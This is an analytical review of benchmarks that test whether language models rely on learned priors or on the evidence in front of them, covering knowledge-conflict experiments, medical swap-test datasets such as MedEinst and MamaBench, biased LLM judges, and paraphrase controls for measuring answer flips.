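| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The claim about instructions has strong support here, since changing only the instruction moved every model by at least 29 percentage points. The claim about well-known facts also has support. After GPT-5.5 gave its own answer, it followed the false sentence on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71% of those about famous ones. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by Wikipedia page views, as a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in the training data, so that frequency probably explains the difference. This isn't obviously a fault, because a reasoner should give up a well-established fact less easily than a half-remembered one.

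*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that a fact's rate of change predicted resistance to contrary texts better than its popularity did. Oddly, these texts were less persuasive about changeable facts than about fixed ones. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect in PopQA when measuring change by the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, but PopQA consists mostly of facts that don't change.

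Of the framework's claims, the one about document quality gets the least support from the new experiment. Jeripity Venkata used only one kind of sentence and bases the claim on the contrast between Longpre's results and Xie's, which came from very different models. The paper also reports only that Longpre's models kept to memory 47% of the time, when the results ranged from almost never to three-quarters of the time. Xie's comparison of swapped names with fluent passages is much better evidence for the claim because it used the same questions and models for both.

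In the second column of the table, the prompt also included a warning that a new source disagreed. The "sentence alone" prompt had no such warning, so some of the drop may come from the warning rather than from the model's earlier answer. Under the framework, the low ratios in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* result from the large number of passages, but that model had trained on several passages at a time, which could also have lowered the ratios.

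The results in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) are hard to reconcile with the 100% column. The study gave models passages that agreed with or contradicted what they had learned, and varied the task. Contradiction hardly affected performance when the task was to copy out the relevant sentence. But when GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contrary passage than with an agreeing one. When it had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible contrary passage and to 71.8% with an implausible one.

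Jeripity Venkata's sentences closely matched the wording of the questions ("The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter"), so following them was almost a copying task. Sun's models had to find the answer in a longer passage, write an explanation and choose among four options. This could explain the gap, although the models and questions also differed. An evaluator can use the framework as a list of conditions to hold constant, but not to predict how often a given model will follow a given text. Studies of models' internal workings have not produced a simple rule either. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) reports that components that favour memory can switch to favouring context, or the reverse, when the conflict changes slightly.

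### Reasoning over altered documents

A model can stop repeating a remembered answer and still depend on familiar material. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the altered documents coherent. For example, the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. Each document had 12 questions and ten altered versions. The people and places in a fully altered document don't exist, so it contradicts little that a model has learned. Comparing results on the original and altered documents measures how much a model benefits from already knowing the subject.

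All nine models did worse on the altered documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the edits, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, lost 7.8 points. The largest single drop, 15.7 points, was on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three of the nine models did significantly worse, which makes it less likely that accuracy fell just because invented names make a text harder to process.

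When the models got a reasoning question wrong on an altered document, they gave the true Wikipedia answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, so the memorisation ratio leaves out nearly all their errors. In diagnosis, a model could similarly misread an unfamiliar combination of findings and name a disease that is neither the usual diagnosis nor the one the findings support. That answer would not be prior-driven, but it would still be a failure to use the evidence. An evaluator who counts only errors that match the usual diagnosis would miss it.

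Replacing only some of the details again made the text conflict with what the model had learned, because familiar names appeared beside false facts. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose to about half, then partly recovered as the share rose further. More reasoning didn't remove the effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the accuracy gap between real and invented documents was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest.

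### Cancer trials with reversed results

Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) report the most direct medical test in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. They asked three commercial models whether each of 250 published cancer trials had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it set out to test. The models had to reply with one word, "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE". The trials appeared in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023, so they may well have been in the models' training data.

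Each trial came in five versions. The first gave the title and abstract, the second only the title, and the third only the DOI, the code that identifies a publication. For the fourth, the researchers edited the abstract to reverse the reported outcome, changing as little else as possible. The fifth added the trial's true DOI to the reversed version. The table gives accuracy, and in its last two rows the correct answer is the reversed outcome.

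| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and reversed abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Title, reversed abstract and true DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Of the 250 trials, 146 were positive, so a model that always answered "POSITIVE" would score 58.4%. The DOI-only scores are not far above that, and the margins of error for Gemini and Claude include 58.4%. But when accuracy is calculated separately for positive and negative trials and then averaged, a model with no information would be expected to score 50%, and these three scored between 63% and 66%. The DOI therefore gave them some information. They may have recognised particular trials or used the journal and year, which a DOI can reveal. Giving the models the wrong trial's DOI would help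 to separate these explanations, but Windisch and colleagues did not run that control.

The titles were much more informative, and the models were right 79% to 88% of the time from the title alone. Few titles can have stated the result, because the researchers had to edit only 13 of the 250 when they reversed the outcomes. The models must have used hints in the wording, general expectations about such treatments, or memory of the trial itself.

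The models followed the reversed abstracts in 96% to 99% of cases, even though most of these abstracts still carried the original title, which on its own would have pointed the models towards the true outcome. An evaluator who saw only the removal conditions might wrongly conclude that most of the models' success came from prior knowledge. Performance without the evidence is therefore a poor guide to how a model uses evidence it is given.

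Restoring the true DOI made almost no difference. The largest change was a drop in Gemini's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.92, or about four answers, on the 104 trials whose edited abstracts reported success. Windisch and colleagues read the small declines as a sign that identifiers occasionally compete with the text, which is possible, but the margins of error overlap.

The edited abstracts in this study stated the outcome outright, so the conflict was obvious. Windisch and colleagues warn that models may perform worse when the evidence is incomplete or subtly contradictory. They also note that the editing may have left unnatural wording that revealed the answer, which might be why GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored slightly higher on the reversed abstracts than on the real ones.

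### When following the text is the wrong goal

A model that follows any text would score perfectly on the reversed trials. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far models will follow the text they are given. They started from 203 questions about whether a treatment does better or worse than an alternative, each with the trial reports that experts had used to answer it. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 altered questions.

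The nine models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain. Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the altered questions than for the originals, so they detected the problem to some extent. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment, about as often for toxic substances as for invented words. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, every model's rate of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher than for the original questions. In some cases the written reasoning tried to make sense of the absurd treatment, as when one model suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

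Mo and colleagues also tried having another model flag implausible evidence, and having the model answer from its own knowledge before it saw the reports. Both methods made the two models they tested slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

These results also bear on the three-situation framework. Swapping names made Xie's texts incoherent enough for the models to resist them, but here the same kind of edit produced far more absurd texts, and the models showed little resistance. One likely reason is that the questions also contained the replacement. A model has a stored answer to a question about the capital of the USA, but none to a question about how bowling balls compare with a standard treatment.

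Not all of these answers should count as errors. An invented word could be the name of a new drug, in which case it is sensible to trust the trial. The models were also asked for a conclusion "given these studies", so a model that reports what the studies found has followed its instructions. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know how a model should respond to every such text, but they argue that it should at least question evidence that a healthcare provider would question.

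Judging whether a treatment works is different from stating what a report contains, and prior knowledge should inform that judgement. A treatment that was very unlikely to work can remain unlikely to work after one favourable report, just as cancer can remain unlikely after the positive mammogram. A model that concluded from that report alone that the treatment works would be relying too heavily on the text. It is also possible to rely too heavily on a patient's notes. If they give a feverish woman's temperature as 73 °C, a doctor should assume a typing error.

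### How the choice of judge changes the result

One-word answers are easy to score, but evaluators often use another language model to judge longer ones. The facts that the judge has learned can bias its marks. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the annotators agreed with each other (0.90). In one case, the passage recommended treating toothache with motor oil, and a model repeated this, as the test required. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

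In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn short lists of claims about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, some contained false claims about real things, and some were about invented things. Judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences reproduced the lists. Sentences based on false claims scored 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones when Kimi K3 was the judge, and 0.177 points lower when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same sentences.

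Kimi was the more reliable of the two. On a held-out sample of 108 sentences, its agreement with human ratings was 0.711, against 0.350 for DeepSeek, even though the researchers had used DeepSeek to refine the judging instructions. DeepSeek had looked acceptable on the first sample, where 81% of its ratings were within one point of the human ones. A judge can be accurate on most sentences and still mark down the ones it disbelieves, so overall agreement can hide this bias.

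Even the small difference of 0.049 points under Kimi may not be real. Compared with the human ratings, Kimi was too generous by 0.35 points on true facts and by 0.16 on false ones, and that gap of 0.19 is about four times as large as the difference itself. Models sometimes wrote the correct fact instead of the false one in the data. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given the false date 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the correct year, 1620. Such cases were too rare to affect the averages much.

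Evaluating diagnoses carries the same risk, since a judge biased toward influenza may underrate a well-supported diagnosis of dengue. Requiring answers to come from a fixed set, as Windisch and colleagues did, largely avoids the problem. Where that isn't possible, people should rate a sample of answers from typical and atypical cases, and the evaluator should compare the judge's errors on typical cases with its errors on atypical ones.

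### Stated answers and inferred diagnoses

Most knowledge-conflict tests use texts that state the answer directly. The reversed abstracts reported that a trial had succeeded or failed, and PopQA passages named the director. *HealthContradict* (2026), a benchmark of conflicting biomedical documents, separates explicit, simple contradictions of this kind from the implicit and complex ones in real documents. Artificial conflicts can also exaggerate a problem. Augenstein reports that strong conflicts are rare in the texts that search systems retrieve, and that models disregard real texts less often than artificial ones.

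A patient's notes usually contain findings rather than a diagnosis. If the notes of the woman at the dengue clinic included "this patient has dengue", almost any current model would answer "dengue", but with a positive NS1 result the model has to infer the diagnosis. There is some evidence that prior knowledge matters more when a model has to make such an inference. In *Task Matters*, passages that contradicted what the model had learned hardly affected copying but lowered accuracy when the model had to answer from the passage. In *MemoReason*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points when the document stated the answer and 7.8 when the model had to reason to it, although several other models lost about the same amount in both cases.

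An unusual patient also doesn't contradict the base rate. "Nine in ten of these patients have influenza" is still true when this patient has dengue. By contrast, a passage in which Néma is the capital of France contradicts the model's knowledge that the capital is Paris, so the model has to reject one of them. The model also can't set its learned knowledge aside when diagnosing a patient, as it could when Jeripity Venkata told it to use only the document, because it needs that knowledge to interpret a positive NS1 result. To test whether a model draws the right inference, an evaluator has to change the findings and leave the diagnosis unstated.

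## Paired cases in which the deciding findings are swapped

A swap test changes the deciding findings in a case, keeps the rest, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. For example, two sets of clinic notes might both describe fever, headache and aching muscles, but one reports a negative NS1 test for dengue and the other a positive one. A model that always answers "influenza" is right only on the negative cases, so it scores 50% when cases are graded separately and 0% when both answers in a pair must be right.

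Accuracy on single cases depends on both a system's ability to tell two classes apart and its bias towards one of them. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes these in terms of signal detection theory. Paired cases can separate the two. Bias alone can produce high accuracy if most test cases belong to the favoured class, but it can't get both cases in a pair right, because each pair needs two different answers. Guessing still can, since a model that picked between the two diagnoses at random for each case would get both right in a quarter of pairs.

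The new finding also has to be strong enough to change the diagnosis. If everything else about a patient favours influenza over dengue by 9 to 1, a positive dengue test with a likelihood ratio of 5 still leaves influenza ahead, and an answer key that required "dengue" would penalise correct reasoning. Whoever writes the key therefore has to judge the whole altered case.

### How MedEinst builds its pairs

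*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Its name refers to the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar way of solving a problem stops people from finding a better one.

The paired cases come from 226,814 patient records in DDXPlus, a public dataset for automatic diagnosis, filtered to those in which the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor differed in probability by less than 0.5%. A language model turned each remaining record into a first-person account, which is the control case. The model then used only DDXPlus's symptom lists to find the phrase that was most typical of the correct diagnosis and not typical of the competitor. It chose a finding of similar clinical weight from the competitor's list and rewrote only the sentence containing the phrase, replacing the old finding with the new one. The correct diagnosis for this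 altered account, the trap case, should now be the competitor.

Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged every trap case, and a pair stayed in the benchmark if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis. Four experienced doctors then reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs.

In one pair, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. At least one relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The two cases differ only in his own medical history. In the control case, he has had a pneumothorax before, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the trap case, he has had a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot that has reached the lungs. A baseline model answered "pneumothorax" in both cases.

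### What the scores count

Chen and colleagues report three measures:

baseline accuracy = control cases diagnosed correctly ÷ all pairs

robust accuracy = pairs with both cases diagnosed correctly ÷ all pairs

bias trap rate = pairs in which the model gave the old diagnosis to both cases ÷ pairs with a correct control case

GPT-5 had a baseline accuracy of 54.3%, a robust accuracy of 15.8% and a bias trap rate of 51.9%. Out of every 100 pairs, it diagnosed about 54 control cases correctly. In 28 of those 54 pairs, it gave the old diagnosis to the trap case too. In 16 it changed to the new one, and in the remaining 10 it named a third disease. The bias trap rate excludes the other 46 pairs.

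The table gives the same breakdown, per 100 pairs, for seven of the 17 systems tested. The last column is the share of pairs with a correctly answered control case in which the model also answered the trap case correctly.

| Model | Control correct | Kept old diagnosis | Changed correctly | Third answer | Bias trap rate | Changed correctly, as share of control correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
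| GPT-5 | 54 | 28 | 16 | 10 | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 33 | 11 | 10 | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44 | 24 | 11 | 9 | 54.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 43.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41 | 18 | 11 | 12 | 43.3% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 36.7% | 21% |

A model can lower its bias trap rate by making other kinds of mistakes, so the rate means little without the model's other results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clearly lower rate than GPT-5, but the two switched to the correct new diagnosis equally often. When Claude was wrong, it more often chose a third disease. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest bias trap rate of any model tested on its own but was among the worst at finding the new diagnosis.

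GPT-5 was not simply choosing at random between the two diagnoses, although that would also produce a bias trap rate near 50%. When it named one of the two diagnoses for the trap case, it chose the old one 64% of the time, compared with 75% for Gemini and 59% for Claude. These figures would have been close to zero if the new finding had decided the answers. Some of the correct changes may still be luck, because rewriting a sentence can change an answer for no medical reason. Measuring that effect requires a paraphrase control.

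### Whether stronger models have stronger priors

Chen and colleagues sum up their results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They argue that larger models learn the usual patterns of disease so well that they become overconfident in their first impression. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this account. They had the highest baseline accuracy of the standalone models and bias trap rates above 50%.

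Most of the other results don't fit the explanation that a model's own knowledge leads it to overlook the case evidence. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 235 billion. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness, and GPT-5 had the highest robust accuracy of any standalone model.

The difference in which pairs each rate covers also weakens the comparison between models. GPT-5's set contains at least 12 pairs in every 100 that Claude's does not, because Claude got their control cases wrong. Nobody knows whether the old diagnosis is harder to give up in those pairs. Comparing models only on pairs whose control case they all diagnosed correctly would remove this problem.

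"Priors" is also a doubtful word for what the test measures. Chen and colleagues chose near ties, so knowing how common each disease is would give a model little reason to prefer the old diagnosis. A model could still keep that diagnosis because of resemblance, since all but one of the sentences in the trap case come from a patient who had the old disease. In the terms used earlier, MedEinst tests the pull of a familiar picture and provides little evidence about the effect of prevalence.

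Models may still be biased towards particular diseases. Pneumonia and pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, had high bias trap rates in almost every model. Their frequency in the training corpus might explain this, but prevalence alone would not, since pericarditis is far less common than pneumonia. A cleaner test would change the disease in both directions, from common to rare and from rare to common. If models favour common diseases, they should switch from a rare diagnosis to a common one more readily than the reverse.

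### Doubts about the altered cases

Keeping the old diagnosis is an error only if the altered case points to the new one. The young man with chest pain still smokes and has a family history of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which both favour that diagnosis, but his history of thrombosis favours an embolism. Most doctors would want a scan before choosing, and "pneumothorax" is not an absurd first answer.

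Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, examined this sort of conflict in five small open models. They showed the models different combinations of findings from DDXPlus and two other datasets, and measured how each combination changed the models' preference between diagnoses. On DDXPlus, findings that competed or cancelled out accounted for 47% of the total strength of these combined effects. Reviewers with medical training examined 130 of the stronger effects and judged 111 clinically valid. Of the 40 that involved competing evidence, they judged 36 valid and none invalid. The unchanged text in a trap case is therefore also evidence, and a model that gives it weight may be doing what a doctor would do.

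The near ties between the old diagnosis and its competitor are some reason to trust the intended answers. Chen and colleagues call the probabilities "prior", but their algorithm reads them from each patient's record, so they probably already reflect the findings. If the two diagnoses were about equally likely while the text still included the finding that favoured the old one, removing that finding should put the competitor ahead, and adding one that favours the competitor should widen the lead. The near ties also make the control cases close to a toss-up, which may be why even GPT-5 got barely half of them right. But this reasoning depends on DDXPlus's probabilities, and a doctor might doubt that a young smoker with a previous collapsed lung is just as likely to have an embolism.

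The model judges add little reassurance that the new diagnosis is more likely than the old one, because they were given the intended diagnosis and asked only whether the text made it "plausible and likely". All three judges were also among the models tested. This overlap probably doesn't explain the high bias trap rates, because the judges should have kept pairs in which they could recognise the new evidence, which would have helped them on the test.

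The doctors' review is better evidence. The doctors answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, covering the plausibility of both cases, the logic of the deciding findings, the diagnoses and the editing. Chen and colleagues counted a pair as valid only if it passed all seven, and 96.1% did. Agreement between the doctors was good (0.79, where 1 is perfect). The 96.1% is hard to reconcile with the 94.3% pass rate on one of the questions, because any pair that passes all seven must also pass that one. But even if one pair in twenty were faulty, that could not explain why GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis in half of its eligible pairs.

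The review does not show how strongly each trap case favours the new diagnosis, because agreeing that a stated diagnosis is appropriate is easier than arriving at it. Having doctors diagnose the trap cases without seeing the intended answer would provide the missing comparison. If they also said "pneumothorax" a third of the time, GPT-5's score would be weaker evidence of error. MedEinst is good evidence that leading models of 2025 often gave the same diagnosis after an important finding had changed, but weaker evidence of how often that was a mistake.

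### Newer models on pairs written by doctors

In *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller swap test on later models. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, birth and childhood illness, changing as few details as possible to alter the diagnosis. A change could be a different or more severe symptom, a new risk factor, different timing or an additional condition.

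GPT-5.4 diagnosed 77.4% of the original cases correctly and got both cases right in 57.6% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.0% and 60.8%. The weakest model, GLM-5, scored 54.8% and 27.2%. The two most accurate standalone models were also the least likely to fail the altered case after diagnosing the original correctly, which suggests that better models are not more prone to this error.

Adewuyi and colleagues also report a "bias trap rate" of about 26% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they count every failure on the altered case, not only repeats of the old diagnosis. By that definition, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71% instead of 52%. The difference between 71% and 26% does not measure progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, because the cases are different and MedEinst selected for near ties.

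The broader definition makes it hard to tell whether a model repeated the old diagnosis or found the second case difficult. Adewuyi and colleagues published full counts for GPT-4o, which could consult reference texts. In one configuration, it got 155 original cases right but failed the altered versions of 61 of them (39%). It got 62 originals wrong and failed the altered versions of 26 of those (42%). A model that tended to repeat the original diagnosis should have failed more often after getting the original right. Gaps in its knowledge would cause it to fail both cases in a pair, raising the failure rate after a wrong original, so the two effects could be cancelling out. Counting how often the model repeated the old diagnosis would help separate them.

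Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers and was instructed to be strict about qualifiers that would change the treatment. Some answers marked wrong may therefore name the right disease with the wrong severity, which is a clinical error but not one driven by base rates.

### Questions built to trigger a habit

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, tested for the Einstellung effect without using paired cases. They wrote mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests a standard response but another fact makes that response wrong. In one question, a lethargic patient takes two blood-thinning drugs, which would normally raise concern about bleeding in the brain, but he has a fictional condition in which the brain is absent. GPT-4o chose to reverse the blood thinning,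 citing a possible brain haemorrhage, when the correct option was to obtain more history.

Other questions place a measurement near a familiar threshold but change what counts as normal. In one, a man who has always lived on a space station usually has a blood pressure of about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, and his pressure is now 75/59. GPT-4o chose a powerful drug to raise it, but the correct answer was to try to wake him. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, which tests whether a model will wait when the facts don't yet justify acting.

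In the published version of the study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 50%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. Five doctors averaged 66%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their expert review checked the questions' content but did not establish that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. The questions have no ordinary versions for comparison, such as the same patient with a brain, so a wrong answer could also come from missing knowledge or from confusion at a bizarre scenario.

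Newer models did much better. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the same questions to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Neither its score nor those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the doctors' average of 66%. With only five doctors, that average could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 75%, so the comparison suggests that these models and the doctors performed roughly equally well, but it is too imprecise to rank them.

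Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the doctors had missed. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% of these and reliably wrong on 25%. The researchers suggest that such models may be less prone to fixation than people. But the comparison is unfair to the doctors, because the researchers chose questions that most of them had missed, and any test-taker with different weaknesses would look good on those. The questions had also been public since February 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them, which could have inflated the whole improvement.

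### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. They kept the patient descriptions the same but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one example, a newborn has a foot that turns inwards, which usually corrects itself, and the original answer was "Reassurance". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of these.

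Every model did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table don't match on which model had which drop. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) matches the text, reporting drops of over 25% for GPT-4o and over 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

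Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers" changes what a model has to do, so even a model that reasons through the medical problem could score lower. Bedi and colleagues argue that such a model should score the same, because the medical problem is unchanged. But a model can choose "Reassurance" just by finding it better than the alternatives, whereas it has to reject every alternative outright to choose "None of the other answers". When a question asks for the best next step, a second-best step can look acceptable. Models may also have learned that "none" is rarely the correct option in an exam. Doctors did not take the altered test, so nobody knows how much their scores would have dropped too. The study shows that these models relied on the options to some extent, but it cannot show that they ignored the patient's findings.

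Later models still depend on the answer options. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a substantial drop in accuracy for nearly all models when no listed answer was correct. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) withheld the options and had another model mark the free-text answers. Mean accuracy across 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it and a guess no longer has a one-in-four chance of being right.

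The same study tested whether the models had memorised the exam questions. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four when shown only the answer options. They were still accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation does not seem to explain most of their success.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

These tests give very different impressions of models from the same period. GPT-5.1 matched doctors on mARC, but when GPT-5 got a control case right on MedEinst, it also got the paired trap case right only 29% of the time. Better models can explain the rise in mARC scores from 2025 to 2026, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are too close together for model improvement to explain this contrast.

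A more likely reason is the kind of evidence involved. Long written reasoning may help more when a finding rules out a diagnosis than when it has to be weighed against other findings. A missing brain rules out a brain haemorrhage, so a model that notices this and reasons logically will reach the answer. A past thrombosis only makes an embolism more probable, and the model has to weigh it against everything that still suggests a collapsed lung. No study has tested this explanation directly, but an evaluator could write two altered versions of each case, one in which the new finding rules out the old diagnosis and one in which it only makes that diagnosis less likely.

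The form of the question matters too. The strange details in mARC questions may reveal that they are tricks, and the answer options always include the correct one. In MedEinst, the altered sentence looks like any other line of a medical history.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, measured the effect of question format by giving seven systems six clinical scenarios in both multiple-choice and free-response versions, with the same patient and images in each. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. Neither format was consistently easier, so an evaluator can't correct for the difference by adjusting scores by a fixed amount.

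ClinEdge also tested newer models than the other tests did. Its 32 real cases each contain a feature that experienced doctors expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5 cases, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 7 each, and the best systems passed 8. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, as we would expect if they shared a habitual answer.

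One would also expect it if they all misread the same X-ray. All but two of the cases depend on X-rays or other scans, and none is paired with a version that removes the misleading feature. The low scores show that recent systems fail on such cases, but not whether the cause is reliance on the usual answer or poor image reading. Among these studies, only MedEinst and MamaBench change the patient's findings and score both versions, and the newest models tested in either were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

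## Telling the use of evidence from sensitivity to wording

An edit cannot change a fact in a case without also changing the words, so when a model's answer changes, either may be the cause. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this undermines the usual reading of such experiments, which attributes any change in the output to the one detail that was edited.

One study swapped all the gendered words in 919 MedQA diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender has no bearing on the answer. Separately, it reworded one sentence of each question without changing its meaning. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be chance, so the 14.9% does not establish gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its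 answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference is probably real, but it suggests a much smaller gender effect than the 7.4% alone would.

Studies without this comparison are still appearing. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to 150 MedQA questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers. They did not measure how often paraphrasing the questions changed the answers. Their template also gave most patients an age of 45, so one question introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described a 25-year-old woman. That contradiction alone could change a model's answer.

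### A paraphrase of the same size

The remedy is a paraphrase control, a rewording that keeps the meaning and shows how much answers change because of wording alone. It has to change about as much text as the edit under study, because too light a paraphrase would make the edit look important, while one that is too heavy could hide the edit's effect. When Yang and colleagues increased the paraphrased share of medical messages from 5% to 60% of the text, the proportion of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on whether patients could look after themselves at home rose from 6% to 14%.

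Their procedure first measures the share of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) that the edit changes. Another model then paraphrases the original text, trying up to 50 times to come within half a percentage point of that share. In one message, from a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes, the gender swap changed a single token, so the matching paraphrase only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

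The model under test answers all three versions of each case. For each case, the researchers subtract how far the answer moved after the paraphrase from how far it moved after the edit. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Comparing within cases matters because some cases are so close that almost any change tips the answer. A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so the researchers redraw the set of cases at random many times and count how often the edit still has a higher flip rate than the paraphrase.

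### What a flip rate misses

Suppose an edit changes the probability a model gives influenza from 0.95 to 0.85, and the probability it gives dengue from 0.05 to 0.15. Influenza is still the most probable diagnosis, so the edit does not count toward the flip rate, even though the probability of dengue has tripled.

Jensen-Shannon divergence does record the shift. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 0.90 and 0.10:

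original against average = 0.95 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.024

edited against average = 0.85 × log₂(0.85 ÷ 0.90) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.018

The divergence is the mean of these two figures, about 0.021. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 has a divergence of only 0.0003, even though it counts as a full flip.

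Models often pick their answers at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then the flip rate does register the shift, but barely. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the relation for a choice between two answers:

expected flip rate = average disagreement between repeated runs + (change in probability)²

In the example, two runs of the original case would disagree 9.5% of the time and two runs of the edited case 25.5%, for an average of 17.5%. One run of each would disagree 18.5% of the time. The ten-point shift adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, so a flip rate no higher than the model's ordinary inconsistency does not show that the edit had no effect.

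Calculating divergence requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial models, including Claude, don't reveal. An evaluator can estimate them by running each case many times. Divergence also doesn't show the direction of a shift, so a shift towards dengue and an equal shift away from it can look the same.

### Re-testing earlier findings

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that language models were more sensitive than human readers to a patient's gender and writing style. They altered medical cases by swapping or removing gender, or by making the patient sound unsure or excitable. Four models and 36 medical students then judged whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, or needed resources such as a test.

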